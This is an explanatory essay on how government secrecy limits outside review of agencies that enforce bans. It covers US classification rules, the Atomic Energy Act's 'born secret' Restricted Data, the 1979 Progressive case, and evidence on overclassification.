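# Secrecy and the outside review of agencies that enforce bans

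## Bans, the agencies that enforce them, and how classified information works

Governments ban some activities outright, such as making chemical weapons or selling certain drugs, and often set up an enforcing agency, national or international, whose main task is to detect and stop them. Suppose the law behind one of these agencies is about to expire, and a legislature must decide whether to renew it. The agency's director testifies that the danger remains but that the evidence is classified, which means that only people with official clearance and a need for it may lawfully receive it. Legislators who cannot see the evidence must then vote with little way to tell whether the director is right.

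Congress faced something close to this in June 2026, when Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act reached its expiry date. The section lets the National Security Agency collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Lawmakers had long warned of the risks of a lapse, though there was debate about what its effects would be, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). Attempts to extend it temporarily failed "in bipartisan fashion", as ABC News reported in *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026), and the authority lapsed. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blamed President Trump's attempt to tie renewal to an unrelated voting bill. The parallel is loose because Section 702 authorizes surveillance and does not enforce a ban, but legislatures do put expiry dates on secret programs,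 and the renewal vote can depend on something other than the evidence.

### Whether an agency should exist, and whether it behaves

A sunset review is a scheduled inquiry into whether an agency or law should continue. Texas has run them since 1977. Each state agency there has an expiry date and closes on that date unless lawmakers have voted to continue it, usually for 12 years, as the Sunset Advisory Commission explains in *What does “Sunset” mean?*.

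Conduct oversight checks whether an agency obeys its rules, such as whether inspectors had the right warrant or staff spent money as the law allows. An agency can follow every rule while guarding against a danger that faded ten years ago, or break its rules often and still be the only thing preventing a serious harm. A legislature therefore learns very little from a clean conduct report about whether renewal is justified.

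In Texas the reviewers must decide whether "a public need exists" for the agency, under the Texas Government Code's *Criteria for Review*. They look at the problem that the agency was supposed to address, how far it has done so, and whether "less restrictive or alternative methods" would serve, in the words of *Tex. Gov't Code Section 325.011*. The commission's own *Sunset Review Questions* also cover burdens on the public and overlap with other agencies. Adapted to an enforcing agency, this comes to four questions:

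1. Does the danger persist? The answer normally sits in a threat assessment, an official judgment of how likely and how harmful the danger is.
2. Does the agency reduce it? Here a reviewer would want the detection rate, the share of actual violations that inspections find, and some idea of how many people the agency deters.
3. At what cost? Budgets are part of this, but so are the burdens on people who were never going to break the ban.
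4. Would something else do as well? A reviewer cannot compare the agency's methods with cheaper or milder ones without knowing roughly what the methods are.

Secrecy can block answers to any of the four questions. The first two are the most vulnerable, because their answers depend on what the agency knows about violators and on what violators would learn from hearing it.

### How information becomes classified

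In the United States, presidents have set most of the rules for classified information. Franklin Roosevelt issued an executive order on military secrets in 1940, and later presidents have repeatedly rewritten the standards, citing their constitutional powers as well as statute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023), the Supreme Court has never directly decided how far Congress may constrain them, though it has suggested that Congress could impose its own procedures. Congress did so for nuclear energy in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created Restricted Data, a category of information that is secret by law from the moment anyone creates it.

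The legal basis of a secrecy rule determines who has to obey it. *Security Classification of Information* explains that an executive order binds the executive agencies, and that officials who ignore it risk a reprimand or their job but don't commit an offense just by doing so. The Office of Nuclear and National Security Information contrasts such orders with statutes, which apply to all citizens.

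President Barack Obama set the main rules for classifying information in *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which has three levels. Information is Confidential if officials could reasonably expect its unauthorized disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they could expect "serious damage", and Top Secret if they could expect "exceptionally grave damage". Officials may classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it, the official classifying it can identify or describe the damage, and its subject falls into one of eight categories. These include intelligence sources and methods, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of protective systems, and weapons of mass destruction. An enforcing agency's threat assessments and inspection methods will often fit several categories. Officials may also classify a compilation of individually harmless facts if together they reveal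 something new, so a table of every violation found in a decade might qualify.

Obama forbade officials to classify information in order to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. This rule matters to a sunset review because a low detection rate is evidence of inefficiency. But the rule only prohibits classifying information for those purposes, so an official who sincerely thinks that publishing the rate would encourage violators may classify it, even if that also hides the agency's failure.

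Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information needs protection, and few people may make it. The Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that supervises the classification system, counted 1,661 officials with this authority across 19 agencies in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Nearly all later classification is derivative. Whoever summarizes or reuses classified material carries its markings over into the new document, so one original decision can fix the status of thousands of later documents. People with a clearance generally don't need special authority to classify derivatively. They work from the source or from a classification guide, in which an agency lists what to protect and at what level.

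The Information Security Oversight Office examined nine classification guides and found defects in eight. Three either gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the user. A separate check of 161 classified documents at five agencies found errors in 34% of them. The most common error was a missing list of sources. This paperwork error does not show that the contents should have been public, but it makes it hard for a reviewer to trace a secret back to the person who first classified it.

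### Who may see it, and for how long

Access to classified information requires a clearance (a favorable decision on the person's eligibility), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know. To establish a need to know, someone in the executive branch must determine that the person requires the information to perform or assist in "a lawful and authorized governmental function". So a scholar who still holds a clearance from an old consulting job cannot use it to read threat assessments for a book. Agencies may waive the need-to-know requirement for historical researchers and some former senior officials, but only after the agency where the information originated finds in writing that access is consistent with national security.

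Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, traces this habit to the civilian scientists who ran the National Defense Research Committee from 1940, during the Second World War. They gave each person only the secret information his own task required, partly to persuade the armed services that academics could keep secrets. General Leslie Groves then applied the rule strictly in the Manhattan Project, the Army's program to build the atomic bomb, where it significantly delayed the work at least once.

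Originator control is the rule that whoever supplied secret information decides who else may see it. Under Obama's order, an agency may normally pass information it has received to another agency whose staff meet the access conditions, unless the supplier has marked it as needing consent. Sharing documents older than the order still requires the supplier's consent. Information from foreign governments gets more protection. Any unauthorized disclosure of it is presumed to do damage, and US officials must guard it at least as closely as the supplying government requires. An enforcing agency that works from tips from an ally or a spy service may therefore hold evidence that its director has no right to show a reviewer, even if the director wants to.

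Classification is supposed to end at a date or event that the classifying official sets. The default is ten years, and the official can choose up to 25. Records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified at 25 years, with nine kinds of exception, some of which can last 50 years or more. Under Texas's 12-year sunset cycle, an agency would go through two renewal votes before a 25-year secret from its first year was declassified.

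There are ways to get information out sooner. Members of the public can request a review of particular documents and appeal a refusal to an interagency panel, and the director of the Information Security Oversight Office can order the release of wrongly classified material. But the panel's members all come from the executive branch, and an agency head who loses can appeal to the president while the information stays secret. The order also provides for exceptional cases, which might include a sunset review, in which the public interest in disclosure outweighs the damage from it. The agency head or a senior official of the agency makes that judgment "as an exercise of discretion", and the provision gives nobody a right to challenge it in court.

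Senior officials have more freedom to release secrets. *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* (DiMolfetta, July 2026) reports the president's remark about Pulte, an official in his administration, and a former official's warning that careless releases could expose cyber tools and get people killed. The Congressional Research Service sees little in practice to stop agency heads from releasing secrets when it suits the government's needs. This is also a problem for reviewers, because the evidence that reaches the public may be the part that helps the agency.

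### What outsiders can get by asking

Under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, anyone may request federal records, and an agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Three of the exemptions in *Title 5* of the U.S. Code matter most for agencies that enforce bans. Exemption 1 covers information that an agency has properly classified under an executive order. Exemption 3 covers information that other statutes protect, such as Restricted Data. Exemption 7(E) covers law enforcement techniques and procedures, as well as guidelines for investigations if disclosing them could help people get around the law. Exemption 7(E) does not depend on classification, so an agency may be able to withhold an inspection manual even after declassifying it.

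A requester who is refused records can sue. The judge considers the matter afresh and may read the records in private, and the agency must justify its refusal. Congress strengthened this review after the Supreme Court, in a 1973 case, deferred to the executive branch's word on what was secret. But the judge decides only whether an exemption covers the records, and the test for classified material does not include whether the public needs them to judge the agency. If the existence of a record is itself classified, officials may decline to confirm or deny that they have it.

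The other route is leaking, which is dangerous for the leaker. The Congressional Research Service notes that no single US law forbids every disclosure of classified information, but several laws cover particular kinds. Under the Espionage Act, unlawfully communicating national defense information can bring up to ten years in prison, and an insider who intentionally exposes a covert agent faces up to 15 years under a separate law. Employees also sign contracts, and the Supreme Court let the government take the profits of a former CIA officer's book because he had not submitted it for review before publishing. An inspector who concludes that her agency is useless, but whose proof is classified, therefore has good reason not to say so publicly.

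### The reviewers, and which of them see secrets

The five main kinds of outside reviewer are legislatures, courts, auditors, independent monitors, and the press together with scholars. Legislatures have the best claim to information. The Freedom of Information Act "is not authority to withhold information from Congress". However, the Congressional Research Service (2020) notes that this provision leaves open whether executive privilege, a president's claimed right to keep some communications confidential, might justify a refusal.

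In practice the most sensitive material goes to a few committees, and members who read it cannot freely share it with the colleagues who will also vote. The intelligence committees have a procedure for publishing secrets against the executive's wishes. The committee votes for disclosure and notifies the president, who has five days to object. If the president objects, the question may go to the full chamber. As of early 2023 the House appeared to have used the procedure once, in 2018, for a memorandum on surveillance during the 2016 election campaign, and President Trump agreed to declassify it before the full House had to vote.

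Judges see classified information when a case requires it. Auditors and independent monitors see it if a law or an agreement gives them access and their staff hold clearances, and this varies considerably between bodies. Journalists and most scholars normally see only what officials have released or someone has leaked.

Other countries divide these powers differently. Britain, for instance, relies more on criminal law, through its Official Secrets Acts. International bodies usually depend on member states for intelligence, and those states keep control of what they share.

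### Secrets that few people dispute

Hardly anyone argues that an enforcing agency should publish everything. The secrets that Obama's order lets officials keep longest are a fair guide to what most people accept. The identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction are not declassified automatically even after 50 years. Codes, intelligence methods still in use and the current weak points of important installations can stay secret past 25 years. An enforcing agency would also keep secret the time and place of its next surprise inspection.

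According to Quist, in 1940 physicists in the United States chose, without any government order, to withhold a measurement showing that graphite would work very well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements but got them wrong, an error that publishing the American result might have corrected. They turned instead to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity.

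A reviewer deciding whether to keep an agency seldom needs a number like that one. Most disputes are about broader facts, such as how large the danger is now and what share of violations the agency catches. It is much less clear that a violator would gain anything from knowing these facts.

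## Restricted Data: nuclear information that is secret by law from the start

Under the ordinary classification system, an official decides that something is secret, so a reviewer can at least ask who decided and why. Congress removed that step for nuclear information. The Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954 are the only US statutes that classify information, according to *Declassifying Classified Information*. The Atomic Energy Commission, which first applied them, was only partly an enforcing agency, because it built the country's nuclear weapons and promoted nuclear power as well as controlling who could have nuclear material. Much of what an outsider needed to judge the Commission was secret by law, but Congress still closed it in 1974. Its history is therefore a useful test of how far secrecy protects an agency.

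### How "dissemination" became "control"

After the war, Congress considered a bill that the Army had helped write but rejected it for giving the military too much power, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. On December 20, 1945, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement that followed the views of the scientists who had built the bomb. Its purposes included "free dissemination of basic scientific information" and "maximum liberality" with related technical information, as quoted in a history from Y-12, the government's nuclear plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

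Section 9 of McMahon's bill, titled "Dissemination of Information", treated theory and experimental results as basic science, which anyone could publish. The processes for achieving those results counted as technical information, which a new Atomic Energy Commission could restrict under the Espionage Act. For example, the Commission could have restricted an explanation of how to run a reaction, but not the finding that it worked.

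Over almost four months of work on the bill, McMahon's committee moved steadily away from this. One reason was the news, in January and February 1946, of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. Another was a gap in the Espionage Act, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), which includes a study by Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian. Secretary of War Robert Patterson told the senators that the Act did not clearly cover people who passed on military information without subversive intent. It also did not cover information that private persons had discovered themselves. Quist adds that, in practice, nobody could find a good dividing line between science and technique.

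In April the committee changed the section's title to "Control of Information". It dropped the distinction between science and technique, deleted the declaration supporting free dissemination, and created the category of Restricted Data. In the purpose clause of the U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), the program became one "for the control of scientific and technical information" that would still permit some dissemination. *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on the history blog Restricted Data, calls the provision "draconian".

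Conservatives in the House wanted to go further, proposing that the Commission could release information only by unanimous vote and that the Army should keep the whole project for another five years. Most of their amendments failed, some narrowly, and President Truman signed the Act on August 1, 1946. The senators who wrote it did not expect the secrets to last. In their report, they described the secrets as facts that "other nations can and will discover" and warned that the protection was weakening day by day.

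### What the definition covers

Congress replaced the Act in 1954, largely so that private companies could build power reactors. It kept Restricted Data with small changes of wording.

| | 1946 Act: "all data concerning" | 1954 Act: "all data concerning" |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | their "manufacture or utilization" | their "design, manufacture, or utilization" |
| Material | "the production of fissionable material" | "the production of special nuclear material" |
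| Energy | use of that material "in the production of power" | use of that material "in the production of energy" |
| Exception | data the Commission finds it can publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security" | data "declassified or removed" from the category under section 142 |

The CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982) defines special nuclear material as plutonium, enriched uranium and any other material the Commission adds, but not natural uranium or thorium. The Commission could therefore widen the secret category by adding a material. An atomic weapon is a device whose main purpose is to serve as a weapon, a prototype or a test device. The missile or aircraft that carries it isn't counted as part of the weapon if it is separable, so facts about a missile's engine fall under ordinary classification.

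The words "all data concerning" cover data regardless of who produced it, who owns it or whether it could do harm. Data leaves the category only if officials release it. Suppose a graduate student with no government connection works out a cheaper way to enrich uranium and writes it in a notebook. On a literal reading, her notes are already Restricted Data, even though nobody else has seen them, because they concern the production of special nuclear material and have not been declassified. She might lack the clearance to keep them. Quist points out that the Act does not forbid having such an idea, but does forbid passing it to people who lack authorization.

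Obama's order could not make her notes secret, because they do not belong to the government. Under the Atomic Energy Act, ownership makes no difference. Nor does any official have to identify damage that disclosure would cause, because Congress made that judgment in advance for the whole subject. A prosecutor would still need to show that she meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or had reason to believe that her disclosure would do so.

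The Commission's staff followed this reading from the beginning, though they did not at first use the term "born classified". J. G. Beckerly, the Commission's director of classification, told Congress in 1953 that reactor information was "born" classified. At the same hearings Oscar Ruebhausen, who chaired a New York bar committee on atomic energy, complained that all atomic data was "born secret". He wanted it "born free", except for categories, such as weapons data, that Congress would name.

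It is doubtful that the drafters intended any of this to apply to private work. Attorney General Tom Clark wrote to the Commission in July 1947 that there was "considerable indication" that they did, but he suggested adding the words "whatever the source or origin" to remove doubt. The Commission sent his letter to Congress, which took no action. Twenty years later the New York City bar's atomic energy committee concluded that Congress had never directly considered private data, because important private research began only after the 1954 Act. A 1980 article in the *George Washington Law Review*, which the House Committee on Government Operations reprinted, found that legislators had generally assumed the government would own or control all Restricted Data. The best evidence that the drafters did mean to include private work is Patterson's remark about private discoveries, which the senators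 heard before they wrote the definition, but it is only one remark by one witness.

### Who can release it, and when

Under the 1946 Act, the five commissioners could release data only if publishing it would not adversely affect the common defense and security. This test was very hard to meet because almost any technical fact might help an adversary a little. In 1954 Congress changed the test to "undue risk", which lets officials accept some danger in exchange for some benefit.

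Section 142 of the Act, which the U.S. Code titles *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, requires the Commission to determine "from time to time" which data it can publish without undue risk, and then to declassify that data. The Commission must also maintain "a continuous review" of Restricted Data and of the classification guides. The Secretary of Energy now holds this authority.

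The duty to review Restricted Data continuously has no deadlines. Documents containing it are exempt from the automatic declassification that applies to most other historical records at 25 years, and they stay secret until someone reviews them. An outsider may well get less from this continuous duty than from a fixed deadline.

A clause in the House bill for the 1954 Act would have ended the classification of any Restricted Data after three years unless officials specifically found, in the last six months of that period, that security still required it. Each renewal would have lasted at most three more years. This was close to a sunset review for individual secrets, with the burden of proof on those who wanted to keep them, but Congress left the clause out of the final Act.

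The 1954 Act created a halfway category, which officials later named Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, this information is still classified. It mainly concerns the military use of weapons, such as their number, power and storage locations. The Commission and the Department of Defense could jointly move such information out of Restricted Data so that military staff could read it with an ordinary military clearance. It still could not go to another country without a formal agreement, and it too is exempt from automatic declassification.

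Formerly Restricted Data can be published only if the Energy and Defense departments agree that the risk is not "unreasonable". Either department can block the release of a figure such as the size of the arsenal unless the president, who settles disagreements, overrules it. Moving data on foreign nuclear programs into the ordinary classification system requires a joint decision with the director of national intelligence, who took over this role from the CIA's director when Congress amended the section in 2013. All these officials belong to the executive branch, so legislators and auditors have no vote on what is released.

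### Private research before 1979

For three decades the Commission controlled private information mostly by asking people to withhold it. In March 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine agreed and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

A harder problem arose in 1960, when several companies wanted to work on gas centrifuges. These machines might enrich uranium cheaply in small plants that would be easy to hide, so the Commission worried about the spread of nuclear weapons. But a company that never asked for the government's data had not signed any agreement to follow the government's rules. In 1964 the Commission's staff drafted a regulation, Part 26, that would have stated publicly that privately generated information could be Restricted Data.

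Wayne Barrett, a lawyer at the Justice Department, replied that he would have expected Congress to say so explicitly if it had meant to take such a drastic step. The Commission's lawyer, Franklin Parks, conceded that Barrett's arguments had "substantial merit" but thought he had ignored the public's fear in 1946 of losing the bomb's secret. When the Commission published a draft in 1967, the New York City bar committee called it unconstitutional. The staff tried to answer such objections with narrower definitions, but some of them then complained that these would let secrets through. The commissioners gave up in 1969 and went back to negotiating contracts that involved no money, in which companies agreed to follow the secrecy rules. According to Quist, four companies stopped their centrifuge research when the Commission asked them to.

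No court had yet ruled on any of this.

### The Progressive case

In February 1979, the freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government never argued that he had seen classified documents. According to *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), he had gathered the design from unclassified materials.

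On February 27 the Department of Energy (DOE) received a copy of the article to check for accuracy. Its reviewers decided that parts of it were Restricted Data. Officials asked the magazine not to publish the article, then said it could if it cut or rewrote those parts. The editors refused. On March 9 the district judge, Robert Warren, temporarily barred publication, as he recounts in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). After a closed hearing, he replaced that order with a preliminary injunction on March 26.

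The government admitted that some of Morland's facts were already public, but argued that public facts could still become dangerous when "drawn together, synthesized and collated", and that Morland's original work was "classified at birth". The magazine answered that the Act banned communicating Restricted Data but did not mention publishing it, and that nobody could know in advance what the ban covered. It also relied on a 1945 appeals court ruling that cleared a man of espionage. He had compiled a report on the American aircraft industry for Germany from magazines, catalogs and exhibits at the New York World's Fair, and the court reasoned that anyone could lawfully have collected the same material.

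Warren sided with the government. The article contained ideas that he could not find in the public realm, and he read "communicates" to include publishing. He compared the two mistakes he might make and wrote that ruling wrongly against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", as quoted in Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*.

Morland had argued that the information should be public so that ordinary citizens could form opinions about nuclear weapons. Warren saw no plausible reason why they needed the technical details for that, and he was probably right about bomb design. But the same secrecy rules cover the size of the stockpile and the safety of the weapons, and it is hard to see how citizens could judge the weapons program without knowing something about those.

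The magazine appealed. While the appeal was pending, Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, sent a letter containing much the same information to three members of Congress and several newspapers on August 27. The government got an order on September 15 to stop a student newspaper in Berkeley from printing it. The government had not known that the *Madison Press Connection* also had the letter, and that paper published it the next day. The Justice Department abandoned its case on September 17. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) on October 1, and Morland's article came out in November.

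As a result, no appeals court decided whether the Act covers information generated by private citizens, or whether an injunction against publishing it is constitutional. Warren did not expressly rule on the born-secret reading. Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)* that Warren's opinion "continues to provide precedent", but a preliminary ruling by one district judge does not bind other courts. The magazine had spent about $250,000 on legal costs, which Warren refused to award it in 1980. Even when the law is unclear, an editor who could not afford such costs would have good reason to back down.

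The case also hindered congressional review of the secrecy rules. A House subcommittee held hearings on them in 1980, but officials from the Justice and Energy departments would not answer many questions while the litigation continued. A settlement that September opened about 95% of the secret court file. But the Justice Department had still not delivered the papers when the full committee had to finish its report, so the committee withheld judgment on the case.

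DOE has since narrowed its own use of the power. Under rules it issued in 1998, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary may decide that privately generated information is Restricted Data, and must do so personally and in writing. The first such decision, in June 2001, covered a method of separating isotopes with lasers. For private work, the rules restore the deliberate decision that the born-secret reading had removed. But a later Secretary could seek to change them, and the Act's definition is as broad as before.

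### Judging the Atomic Energy Commission from outside

In 1950 the Commission wrote that people in a democracy must be able to judge the actions of their officials, and that it should withhold information about so large a public enterprise only for sound security reasons. But it also listed the design, production and stockpiles of weapons among the things to keep secret, so the public could not know how much the Commission was producing in its most important line of work.

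Critics said that the secrecy went well beyond weapons. Ruebhausen objected in 1953 that the Commission had closed off a science, an industry and "a large and steadily expanding Government operation". Four years later the patent lawyer Theodore Kenyon testified that nobody outside the declassification division could be certain what it had released, so outsiders did not dare publish an original thought. This uncertainty would have affected potential critics of the Commission's reactor program as well as engineers.

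Congress relied on a single committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, to oversee the Commission. The committee had members from both chambers, and the Commission had to keep it fully informed, so committee members knew things about the program that other legislators could not. The committee also drafted the bill that became the 1954 Act. It strongly supported the program it oversaw. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, McMahon, then its chairman, and William Borden, its staff chief, joined a campaign to persuade the government to develop the hydrogen bomb.

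An overseer like this is likely to ask why the agency isn't moving faster, and less likely to ask whether it should exist. Other legislators had little basis for asking that question. However, the committee did give critics of secrecy several public hearings between 1953 and 1958. In 1956 a panel under Robert McKinney advised it to limit the born-secret rule to weapons. The committee did not change the definition, and it seems to have held no more hearings on the subject after 1958.

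In one documented case, secrecy about government doctors' experiments on people served the Commission's reputation. Doctors working for the bomb project had injected plutonium into hospital patients to learn what the body did with it. On April 17, 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood wrote to an official at the Commission's Oak Ridge office that he wanted no document on human experiments released that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", according to the transcript by the blogger Valtin (2012). Neither was a ground for secrecy under the 1946 Act, whose test concerned defense and security. Medical research was also one of the first fields the Commission opened to unclassified work, which makes withholding these documents look more deliberate.

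President Clinton created an advisory committee on the experiments in 1994. Its final report, available as DOE's *Human Radiation Experiments*, cites Haywood's memo. According to the report, the declassification staff in May 1947 were reading "human experiment" broadly, to include routine checks on workers and accidental exposures. A Colonel Cooney told them that only experiments in which someone had intentionally put material into a person needed to be secret. His narrower reading allowed the release of routine medical records but kept back those most likely to cause a scandal.

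One report on the plutonium injections was unavailable to the public until 1971, although plutonium safety procedures widely relied on its data. The advisory committee, in the text on DOE's site, said the report was likely to cause embarrassment because of letters that the Commission's general manager sent in 1947. The letters set rules for human experiments, including an expectation that the research "may have therapeutic effect". Anyone who read the report could have compared the injections with those rules.

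The committee concluded that the radiation had probably done less harm than the secrecy and the later failures to deal honestly with the public, as quoted in AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995). The memo does not show how much of the Commission's other secrecy had similar motives. But outsiders could not find out at the time, and finding out eventually took a presidential committee, hundreds of thousands of pages of records and almost half a century.

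### What Congress closed in 1974

The abolition of the Atomic Energy Commission looks like strong evidence that secrecy does not protect an agency. The Commission held born-secret information and had a friendly overseer, yet Congress abolished it with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974.

But nearly all of the Commission's work continued, and the Act divided it between two agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the regulation of commercial nuclear power. The research and weapons programs, along with the authority to control and declassify atomic information, went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which began work in January 1975 and lasted until 1977, when Congress moved its activities to the new Department of Energy. The definition of Restricted Data stayed the same through both changes.

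Congress later gave the successor agencies further secrecy powers. In 1980 it let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withhold Safeguards Information, unclassified detail about the physical security of commercial nuclear sites and materials. In 1981 it gave DOE authority over some unclassified information of its own. An early version of the 1980 provision would have covered anything whose release "could have" a significant adverse effect. Legislators changed this to "could reasonably be expected to have" because they worried that the agency could otherwise withhold information without showing even a slight probability of harm.

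One of the main purposes of the split was to separate the people who promoted nuclear power from the people who regulated it. Anyone could see the conflict between those roles in the Commission's published duties. The abolition therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that Congress can close an agency full of secrets when the complaint against it does not depend on them. Legislators did not learn from secret evidence that a secret program was unnecessary and then end it. The weapons program, the most secret part, continued under new management. The Joint Committee was arguably the bigger loss, since Congress abolished it in 1977 and nothing with the same combination of powers replaced it.

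### The defense of born secrecy

DOE defended the rule to Congress in June 1980 as vital "in an era of nuclear proliferation and terrorism". The argument is that a new discovery about weapons or enrichment might be so dangerous that it needs protection at once, and the person who makes it may not recognize the danger. If secrecy began only after an official had read the work and made a decision, the author might already have published it. Ordinary classification has less of this problem because the government usually controls the information from the start. The centrifuge is the best example of the risk, since private companies might have developed a cheap route to bomb material with no official involved.

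The Commission's general manager, K. E. Fields, made a different argument in 1956. He said that moving reactor information into the ordinary classification system would let the military decide whether to keep its own reactor work secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a civilian agency had most of that power and had used it to declassify whole fields, so new work in them was unclassified from the beginning. A system that makes information secret from the start might therefore produce more openness than ordinary classification by reluctant military officers, but only if the people in charge of declassification are willing to do it.

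Some of the scientists who built the bomb doubted that secrecy would work for long. In November 1945 General Groves asked a committee under the chemist Richard Tolman, whose members included Robert Oppenheimer, what to release. According to Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, they thought there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but that such control would weaken the country disastrously in the longer term, perhaps in twenty years. Secrecy can also alert rivals. In 1942 the Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov noticed that the leading American nuclear scientists had stopped publishing, concluded that the Americans were working in secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. American silence may, however, have misled the Germans about graphite.

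Officials have released a great deal of nuclear information. The government published a general account of the bomb project, the Smyth Report, two days after the Nagasaki bombing, partly so that citizens could reach informed opinions about atomic policy. One of its tests for harmless information was whether about 15 scientists in a good college laboratory could discover it within a year. In 1947 reviewers recommended releasing more than 1,000 of the about 1,200 documents they examined. Declassification sped up in the 1950s, and Kenyon, a critic of the system, said the Commission had gone from releasing data "by the spoonful" to "by the shovelful".

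Another wave of declassification followed the Cold War. In December 1993, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary disclosed 204 previously unannounced nuclear tests. The Department of Energy's 1998 rules presume that information is unclassified in 14 subject areas and classified in six, and they tell officials to declassify information when there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. Quist questions whether the Atomic Energy Act allows that standard. The rules also let officials classify new information in a field they had already declassified, if the information has not spread widely.

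These releases weaken the claim that born-secret information stays secret forever. They are less helpful to someone deciding whether an agency should continue, because O'Leary disclosed the tests after the Cold War had ended and nearly two decades after Congress had abolished the agency that carried out many of them.

As of late 2026, nuclear information in the United States still appears to be born secret on essentially the terms Congress set in 1954. Congress last amended section 142 in 2013, and the U.S. Code listed no later change as of May 2026. In December 2025, Congress restated a related 1996 provision, on reviewing certain documents before declassification, in another part of the Code.

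## Overclassification: how much there is, why it persists and what inquiries say it costs

Outside the nuclear field, secrecy depends on officials' judgment, which can be wrong. How often it is wrong matters when an agency's director tells legislators that the evidence for renewal is classified. Legislators can place a good deal of trust in the director's word if officials rarely classify anything needlessly, but they have reason to ask for a second opinion if officials needlessly classify one document in four.

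Overclassification means classifying information that never needed protection, classifying it at too high a level, or keeping it classified for too long. An enforcing agency's yearly threat assessment could be overclassified in all three ways. If analysts wrote most of it from newspapers and trade statistics, much of it may not have needed protection. If they marked it Top Secret when Secret would have been enough, fewer legislative staff can read it. If nobody reviews it for 30 years, it may stay secret long after the danger it describes has changed.

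### How much there is

Nobody knows what share of classified information is overclassified. The test for classifying something is a prediction about the damage its disclosure would do, so the answer depends on who applies it. The Committee on Classified Information (1956), which reviewed secrecy at the Defense Department, thought that two reasonable people with equal knowledge could well disagree about the same item. Only people with clearances can check, and nearly all of them work for the government or its contractors.

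The best evidence of how much overclassification there is comes from inspectors who read samples of documents. For fiscal 2008, the Information Security Oversight Office examined more than 1,000 documents and found the classification "subject to question in over 25 percent", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Basic Failures Abound in Classification Program*. This is probably the most useful figure available, but a questionable classification is not always wrong, and one year's inspections may not represent the whole government. The fiscal 2024 sample is less useful because the office gave no separate rate for overclassification.

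Government employees can also formally challenge a classification. They brought 436 challenges in fiscal 2008, up from 275 the year before. In fiscal 2017 they again brought hundreds, of which 8% succeeded, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The low success rate may not mean that officials usually classify correctly, because most of the challenges came from a few agencies and employees can dispute only what they happen to read.

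Estimates based on impressions are much higher than the inspectors' figure. In 1970 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, thought the government could eliminate "perhaps 90 percent" of the classification of technical and scientific information, according to the Moynihan Commission's *Major Reviews of the U.S. Secrecy System*. The task force asked whether the secrecy was worth having, whereas inspectors check a document against the rules and the classification guide. If the guide is too broad, a document can pass inspection even though classifying it protects nothing of value. The inspectors' figure may therefore be too low, while the 90% looks like a rough judgment about one kind of information.

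It isn't clear how many classified documents there are. The last government-wide counts are from fiscal 2017, according to Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). Agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions that year and 49 million derivative ones. The oversight office then stopped publishing totals because the agencies' data was so poor. In fiscal 2024, for example, its inspectors found that most of the hundreds of classified documents one agency had reported creating were email replies and forwards.

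Officials could overclassify a large share of documents without keeping much of importance from the public. The Committee on Classified Information thought that the material officials overprotected was generally not important for the public to know. A reviewer cares about a few documents, such as the threat assessment and the figures behind the detection rate, and the overall rate of overclassification is only a rough guide to whether those documents need to be secret.

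### Why officials classify too much

Officials can lose their jobs or go to prison for revealing a real secret, but they usually face no consequences for classifying something harmless. The Committee on Classified Information said in 1956 that officials tended to "play safe" because their superiors often criticized them severely for letting out sensitive information but rarely for overprotecting it. A House subcommittee under John Moss blamed the same imbalance two years later. The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy (1997), usually called the Moynihan Commission, still found very little accountability for classification decisions.

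The rules leave cautious officials wide discretion to classify. A drafter of President Clinton's 1995 order on classification acknowledged that an official would have to be "unimaginative" not to fit a piece of information into one of its seven categories, according to the commission's chapter *Rethinking Classification*. The phrase "sources and methods" is especially open to broad interpretation. The National Security Act of 1947 required the director of central intelligence to protect them, but neither the Act nor the executive orders that the commission reviewed defined either word. Agencies used the phrase to withhold even material from books, newspapers and broadcasts, arguing that it could reveal how analysts reach their conclusions. In some fields, such as economic analysis, these open sources supplied up to 95% of what the intelligence agencies collected. An agency that enforces a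 ban could use the same reasoning to keep an assessment secret even if every fact in it were public.

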